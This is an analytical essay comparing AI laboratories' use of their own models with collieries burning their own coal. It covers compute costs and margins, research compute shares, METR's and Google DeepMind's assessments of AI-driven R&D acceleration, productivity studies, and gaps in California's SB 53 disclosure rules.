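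Compute is harder to sell during quiet hours. LongYield (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* that in late March 2026 Anthropic tightened its usage limits between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, when demand exceeded what its chips could supply. Those thirty hours are 18 per cent of the week. A laboratory with enough chips for its busiest hours will have some to spare at night, just as a pit that cuts large coal also produces small coal that is harder to sell. The laboratory can use the spare chips for research, although it can also sell time on them to customers who don't mind waiting.

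Research itself leaves smaller gaps in chip use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that chips stand idle between experiments, after failed jobs and while people fix bugs. A chip free for a few minutes at an unpredictable time is hard to rent out, so these gaps may be the closest thing a laboratory has to slack. Other idle chips are less available than they look. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count as idle the spares that a company keeps ready in case others fail, but a chip can't serve as a spare while it is busy with other work.

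A laboratory pays only the running cost of its own model's output, while customers pay a price that includes profit. Coal cost more in town than at the pithead partly because of carriage, which a colliery avoided by burning the coal on the spot. Model output costs almost nothing to send over the internet, so a laboratory saves almost nothing on delivery by using its own. If its chips are already running at capacity, its own use displaces sales to customers, and it gives up nearly the whole price of each sale.

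Outsiders can also get some model output at cost by downloading an open-weight model and running it on rented chips. In tests of computer-security skills, the best open-weight model was six or seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the lag is similar in other work, the laboratory's cost advantage applies only to the newest models.

An unreleased model is the clearest case of something available only inside a laboratory, and only because the laboratory has not put it on sale. Collieries usually sold their best coal and burned the worst, whereas a laboratory may have its best model to itself for a time. Unlike coal, a model can be used repeatedly, but each run takes compute that could have gone to a customer or an experiment.

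Expert staff are the hardest to fit into the comparison. A laboratory already employs people who can spot a model's mistakes, so it can use an unreliable model sooner than a firm that would have to hire them. But their time is expensive, and rival laboratories would pay for it. If a researcher costs $200 an hour and needs three hours to check a job, the checking costs $600, which could easily be more than the cost of the compute. At a colliery, the engine tender's wages were usually small compared with the value of the coal.

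### A job priced at $1,000

Suppose a laboratory charges $1,000 for a large programming job that costs it $400 to run, a margin of 60 per cent. If one of its own researchers wants the same job done on chips that would otherwise be idle, it costs the laboratory $400. If customers are waiting for every chip, the laboratory has to turn away a $1,000 sale to run the researcher's job. It would spend the $400 either way, so the researcher's job costs it the $1,000 a customer would have paid.

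Unsaleable slack was cheap to burn however busy the pit was. The laboratory's cost depends on how busy its chips are, and it can fall outside the obvious range of $400 to $1,000 or somewhere in between:

- A laboratory that must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them has already spent most of the $400. Running the job on an idle chip then adds little beyond electricity.
- A laboratory with full chips may be able to rent more at short notice. If these cost half as much again as its usual ones, the job costs about $600 and no customer has to wait.
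- A subscriber who reaches a usage limit has already paid for the month. The laboratory loses some goodwill, and perhaps a renewal, but not an immediate $1,000.

Anthropic seems to have been short of chips for much of 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second. According to Sacra, which analyses private companies, Anthropic blamed the lower margin mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. Anthropic would have had little reason to buy this compute if it had many idle chips.

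Anthropic's own use of AI could become very cheap if its sales fell. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed itself to huge purchases while its customers are free to leave. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about twenty years of spending at the third-quarter rate. If sales fell, Anthropic would have more computing power than it could sell, much as Griff had more coal than it could sell in 1728–9. It might still rent the chips to someone else, as xAI did, unless demand for AI had fallen everywhere.

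### What the reported margins imply

The 60 per cent margin is an assumption, and published figures vary widely. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, prompted new estimates in October. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives the highest.

| Margin | Source | Cost of the $1,000 job on idle chips |
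|---:|---|---:|
| 40% | Anthropic in 2025, reported by Epoch AI | $600 |
| 44% | Second quarter of 2026, estimated by PitchBook (2026) before the public filing | $560 |
| 60% | Assumed in the example | $400 |
| 85% | Palazzolo, October 2026 | $150 |

According to Sacra, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure, including for research, for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. The compute used to serve customers therefore cost at most $580 per $1,000 of sales, on average. In the second quarter the limit was about $480, so PitchBook's figure of $560 looks too high unless serving customers involved sizeable costs besides compute.

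The 85 per cent figure is possible, but it depends on what the company counts as a cost of sales, which might exclude serving users who pay nothing. If the cost of sales includes all the compute that served customers, and if the figure applied in the third quarter, then serving customers took only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute spending (15 cents out of 58). Research and internal use would have taken most of the rest.

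When a laboratory sells computing at a high margin, its own use costs it little on idle chips but much more on chips that could be serving customers. At an 85 per cent margin, a job priced at $1,000 costs $150 on an idle chip and $1,000 on a busy one, because the laboratory gives up a sale. Epoch AI values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the price customers pay, which is like valuing the slack (small coal) burned by a colliery engine at the price of large coal. The customer price is a fair measure of cost only if OpenAI could have sold the same output.

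### Research and customers

Laboratories rarely publish how they divide their compute. Epoch AI has compiled figures for three companies, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for two smaller Chinese ones, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4,100m | $2,700m | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% |
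| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% |

All three spent more on research than on serving customers. Z.ai's share is so high partly because its revenue was just $27 million in those six months. The Anthropic figures are based on second-hand reports and a projection made near the end of the year, so Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

AI laboratories spend a small part of their research money on final training runs for the models they release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, a tenth of it on final training runs. The share was 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, producing training data and unreleased models.

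A researcher's AI assistant therefore uses compute that could otherwise go to experiments or customers. A laboratory might reserve a fixed share of its chips for research, in which case using the assistant would never lose it a sale but could still delay an experiment. Laboratories also can't always move chips between uses, since they may not be able to use capacity on a partner's cloud for research.

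None of these figures shows how much compute laboratories use to run their finished models for their own work. Griff's records, by contrast, give the share of its coal that the engines burned in one year. Dean and Larsen propose that laboratories separately log "internal inference", which includes coding agents, tests of models and the practice attempts from which models learn. In their sample disclosure, which uses invented numbers, 64 per cent of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 21 per cent goes to customers and 7 per cent is idle.

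### The pressure to save compute

Collieries that burned unsaleable slack (small coal) had little reason to save it. AI laboratories seem to be in a different position, since the evidence suggests they are careful with compute.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that scale, a training method that needs 10 per cent less compute can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

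*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so training a model of a given ability takes about a sixth of the compute a year later. According to Epoch AI, the researchers use test results to place models on a single scale of ability, then compare the scores with each model's training compute to separate statistically the improvement due to extra compute from the improvement due to better software. At the estimated rate, a training run that cost $60 million would cost $10 million a year later, a bigger gain in one year than Watt's engine achieved over the average Newcastle engine.

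Kaplan, writing from inside a laboratory, agrees with the general picture. He says better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and Kaplan says outside estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. If outsiders have overestimated compute more for recent models than for older ones, they have attributed to compute some of the improvement that came from better methods, and the true gain is more than sixfold.

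The rate may not apply to every developer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with made-up numbers, a method improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a small run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A small developer might therefore gain much less than a leading laboratory from the same discovery.

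Running models is also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of that gain came from newer chips, so laboratories benefited from their suppliers' work as well as their own, just as collieries benefited when ironworks learned to cast larger cylinders.

Laboratories seek these savings partly because compute is expensive and partly because a more efficient training method lets them make a stronger model with the chips they have. Competition makes them want stronger models, so they would look for better methods even if compute were much cheaper. The speed of the savings is consistent with a shortage of compute but does not prove that the shortage caused them.

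Using AI in research may make the shortage worse. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from the idea that progress needs both people to think of experiments and compute to run them. One version of the model is:

progress = constant × *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Here *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is research compute. If AI doubles effective labour while compute stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 46 per cent. The value of an additional chip rises by the same 46 per cent, because there are more good experiments to run on it. If the price of chips does not rise, the laboratory should keep buying them until it has twice as much compute.

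The assumption of a steady price is doubtful for 2026, given Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases, but a rising price would make saving compute even more attractive. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, quotes a researcher there who described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". By contrast, a colliery's engine increased the supply of slack, because draining the pit let the miners raise more coal and the slack that came up with it.

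In its need to save fuel, a laboratory is more like a Cornish copper mine than a colliery. Both buy expensive fuel from elsewhere to obtain something valuable enough to pay for it. But laboratories have nothing like the Cornish engine reports, and keep much of what they learn to themselves. The evaluation group METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping other developers move faster.

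## Studies of AI use inside and outside AI laboratories

Collieries were the first businesses to buy Newcomen engines in any number. AI laboratories can only have been the first users of AI in particular kinds of work, above all AI research, since more than a billion people now use AI and very few of them build it.

Even that claim is nearly true by definition, since AI research is what the laboratories do. Programming is a better test because every laboratory does a great deal of it, and so do thousands of other companies, which pay the customer's price for their AI.

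### Which firms use AI

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, which found that a quarter of American firms use AI, compared with more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. The official category of publishing includes software publishers, so many of these firms develop software.

Few of them train large models, and most buy AI at the market price, so cheap compute cannot explain why they are ahead of other industries. Their work is a more likely reason, because models handle text and code well, and programmers can often check the output quickly.

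The survey counts the firms that use AI but doesn't measure how much they use it. A company where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one where AI agents write most of the software. AI laboratories are also too few to affect the averages.

Figures for the share of code that AI writes are more useful. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), a study of how AI affects freely shared software, collects several early ones. In October 2024 AI was writing more than a quarter of Google's new code. By the end of that year it was writing 29 to 30 per cent of the Python functions that American programmers posted on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Google was apparently not using AI for a larger share of its code than programmers in general.

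Anthropic moved faster, and in September 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put Claude's share of the company's code at "70, 80, 90 percent". But *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary software company reached a similar level about seven months later. Google DeepMind reached it later still, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

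| Where | Date | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Google | October 2024 | New code from AI | over 25% |
| US programmers on GitHub | End of 2024 | Python functions from AI | 29–30% |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | Code written by Claude | 70–90% |
| Business software company | April 2026 | Code changes labelled as AI's | about 90% |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Code changes that were about three-quarters AI's work | 44% |
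| Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Same | 91% |

The figures count different things, and Amodei's was a loose remark about a product he was selling. Still, they suggest that Anthropic was early by months rather than years, and that a laboratory could lag behind some of its industry's customers.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Heavy use of AI does not prove a gain from it, and the most detailed outside evidence of a gain is METR's study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept a small team at the company for eleven weeks, until 29 October 2026, whose combined hours equalled about 2.5 full-time posts. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models for the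 work.

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model ability. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that it was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were available. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out the possibility that one exceptional model, Mythos, caused a single jump while the underlying pace stayed the same. A sceptic could still argue this from the public models alone.

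Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than those of its rivals. METR settled on a speed-up of about two, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

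All of this concerns well-specified tasks, where a tester can clearly tell whether the model succeeded. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that progress on messier work may have been different.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without that help.

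Readers cannot check this guess against the published report. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, leaving only METR's conclusion that it found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

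METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Publishing the missing pages would therefore probably not settle the matter. METR's judgement still deserves more weight than the company's, because METR saw the evidence and had no product to sell. However, readers have to take its judgement about the cause of the speed-up on trust.

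Anthropic's earlier public account shows why outside access matters. In August 2026 the company published a risk report that described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

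Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller number. The difference mattered because the company had set a warning threshold at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

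### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra reasons that if AI doubles the pace of progress, it must speed up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. A model's ability depends on both training compute and the quality of the training methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.

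Better methods depend in turn on research labour and compute, as in Tadepalli's model, but Cotra gives the two equal weight. With compute growing no faster than before:

speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in research labour)

Squaring both sides gives a labour speed-up of four to nine times. Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra also notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

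The result depends heavily on the assumed weights. Using Tadepalli's weight of 0.55 for labour, instead of 0.5, lowers the range from 4–9 to 3.5–7.4. Agreement with the staff's own reports is weak support. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such things accurately.

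Thomas Kwa, who also works at METR, tried to estimate the speed-up from the amount of code Anthropic produces, though some colleagues disagree with the approach. One difficulty is that researchers do more than write code. If they spend half their time on code and half on planning and reading results, and every project needs both in fixed proportions, then even instant coding would let them finish only twice as many projects. A much larger rise in code would then mean either that AI was also helping with the other half or that much of the new code was for things nobody would have bothered with before.

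### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic report

Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about its own research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of Google's models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work but people remain involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more compute and more investment in the organisation. AI wrote over 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, yet about 88 per cent of code changes needed people to guide the AI repeatedly or do some of the work themselves.

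This fits poorly with the idea that cheap access to one's own model is what counts. Google has its own chips and data centres, which makes it the leading laboratory most like a colliery burning its own coal. If low running costs were enough to speed up research, Google DeepMind's research should have been among the first to speed up.

The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. According to The News International, Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

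Both accounts may be right. The safety report covers the period up to about September, and the situation could have changed by November. AI might also have sped up some stages of the work without speeding up the whole, which is consistent with the phrase "end-to-end". And a quick run of releases does not show that each model improved on the last by more than earlier models did.

Incentives may explain some of the difference too. A chief describing recent successes to a newspaper has reason to make the laboratory sound advanced, while a company writing a safety report may prefer not to find an acceleration that would call for stricter precautions. Kavukcuoglu said on the laboratory's podcast on 19 November that AI agents controlled part of the compute for developing the next Gemini models, but that the laboratory was still far from a cycle without human intervention, according to Radar Digital's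 *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). Google has not disclosed how much compute the agents control or how much of the recent improvement came from them.

Anthropic's statements to investors concern a threshold in its safety policy. To reach it, according to Cotra's summary, the company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

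In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The filing is therefore mostly a forecast. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress alone, but Anthropic did not say so. A company about to sell shares may face lawsuits if it hides a risk, but it also benefits if buyers believe its technology is improving quickly, so it is hard to treat the statement as evidence either way.

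### An experiment against human experts

A controlled experiment can separate what AI contributes from everything else that changes in a year, which is hard to do with company records. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments compared with people.

The study posed eight research problems of the kind that laboratories work on, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. In each attempt, a "Researcher" decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent did all the coding. The coding agent was the same for every Researcher and was not told whether it was working for a person or a model. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours and had to finish within 120 hours.

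Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the field first but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard.

The study compared the computing time that each expert or model needed to reach a given score. If the best expert took 40 hours and a model took 20, the model got a multiplier of two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It very probably beat the experts, but eight problems are too few to show by how much. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

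Since December 2025, the multiplier for the leading models has doubled about every three months, as newer models have become far quicker at reaching an expert's result. The leading models' final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

The problems also suited AI because they had clear scores and quick feedback, whereas a laboratory may wait weeks to learn whether an idea works in a large training run. Somebody had also already chosen the problems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a new training technique themselves, and the results were much weaker. The agents had to match the improvement from a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15 per cent of that improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing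 time.

*TasteVal* shows what a model can do but does not measure what a laboratory gains by owning one. Opus 5.5 is sold commercially, so a university or a small company could use it to choose experiments in the same way. But the benefit grows with the number of experiments an organisation runs. The large laboratories run the most, so they could gain more than other firms from the same model at the same price.

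### Programmers at other companies

A study by He and colleagues examined a software company that was not involved in building large AI models. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output meant merged pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

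Developers who took up AI early were already far more productive than their co-workers, so simply comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the benefit. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and compared that change with the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use had stayed the same.

The company reached its target only in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI and then kept growing with practice. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the researchers estimated the gain at about 1.5 times. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of it. The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, but each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, and people increasingly approved them without comment. The gain was largest in newer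 projects and barely present in old ones.

The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company was also unusually likely to show an effect because it set no limit on how much AI its developers could use. He and colleagues suggest treating the result as an upper bound for the industry.

That policy makes the study useful for judging the effect of price. The company paid for its developers' AI use, so they had as little reason to economise as a colliery fireman shovelling slack. They still took ten months to double their output, because learning to use the tools was slow even with free access.

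MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

If coding goes up by 180 per cent and releases go up by 30 per cent, programmers are doing more than twice as much coding for each release. Some of the extra work may have gone into better software, but there is no sign in the downloads that users wanted more of it. Teams still have to decide what to build, test it and agree it is ready, and AI may have helped less with those steps.

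Public records have the same weakness. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public code changes credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. According to the study, these counts do not establish how much more usable software there is or whether AI agents caused the increase.

By itself, a high share of AI-written code at Anthropic or Google is also weak evidence about the pace of research there. At Google DeepMind, the share more than doubled in five months, but the company found no significant acceleration.

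### Whether laboratories gain more

| Setting | What the researchers or company measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, assessed by METR | Growth of an ability index | 1.9 times as fast |
| Google DeepMind, its own report | Pace of AI research | No significant change |
| *TasteVal* | Computing time to match an expert | 2.3 times as efficient |
| Software company, He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer | Doubled; about 1.5 times with controls |
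| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Coding activity | Up by as much as 180% |
| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Software releases | Up 30% |

Anthropic's figure of 1.9 is a change in how fast models improve, while the 30 per cent rise in releases is a change in how many products come out, so comparing them does not show that laboratories gain far more than outside firms. A laboratory could double the pace of its research while its ordinary programmers gained no more than programmers elsewhere. The two laboratories also differ from each other by about as much as either differs from the outside firms.

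A fair comparison would measure the same thing inside and outside AI laboratories. Researchers could apply He and colleagues' method inside a laboratory, follow its ordinary product engineers as well as its scientists, and count finished products along with code. They would also need to ask whether the work was worth doing, because an employee with free AI can quickly finish many small jobs that no manager would have paid for.

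Even a clear lead for the laboratories would not show that cheap access caused it. Their staff are unusually skilled, have used the tools for longer, and know what the next model is likely to do. An outside company could test the effect of price by giving randomly chosen teams unlimited AI and charging the others the full price from their budgets. If the teams with unlimited AI gained much more, price would be an important part of the laboratories' advantage.

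Model releases offer another test, because a laboratory's staff often use a new model before customers can buy it. If early access explains the laboratory's advantage, its output should pull ahead of similar firms' during those months, and its lead should shrink once the model goes on sale. If the lead doesn't shrink, skill or low running costs would be better explanations. Researchers could distinguish between these two by studying weeks when the laboratory is short of chips. Staff who use AI heavily only because it costs the laboratory little should then have to cut back.

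Outsiders can't currently run most of these tests, because the tests require records of how much compute a laboratory's staff use and for what.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can detect only some AI use from public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17 per cent of pull requests contained traceable signs of AI-written code. The internal figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind are several times higher. Public projects may differ from private ones, but programmers can also use AI without leaving a trace, so 17 per cent is best read as a minimum.

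The same study measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a change. The rate stayed at around 80 per cent for changes with no sign of AI, and was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of it. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each person contributed, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

Outsiders can study public code, but for anything else they depend on what the companies choose to reveal. Anthropic agreed to give METR access on terms that let the company remove whatever it considered confidential. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena could give legislators the full report without making it public.

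California's SB 53, which has regulated the most advanced AI models since January 2026, treats internal use only as a source of danger. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of any assessments they make of those risks. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires companies to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

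None of this requires a laboratory to disclose how many of its chips run models for its own staff, how much of its research AI carries out, or whether that research has sped up. A company could comply fully, and outsiders still could not tell whether its experience was closer to Anthropic's or to Google DeepMind's. Dean and Larsen propose a log of internal inference, which would be more informative, but SB 53 does not require one.

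The law may also fail to cover some of the most important models. It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, including some that, according to Kaplan, advanced the frontier. Anthropic might use such a model throughout its research without the law's rules on internal use applying, even if the model sped up the work more than a larger one did.
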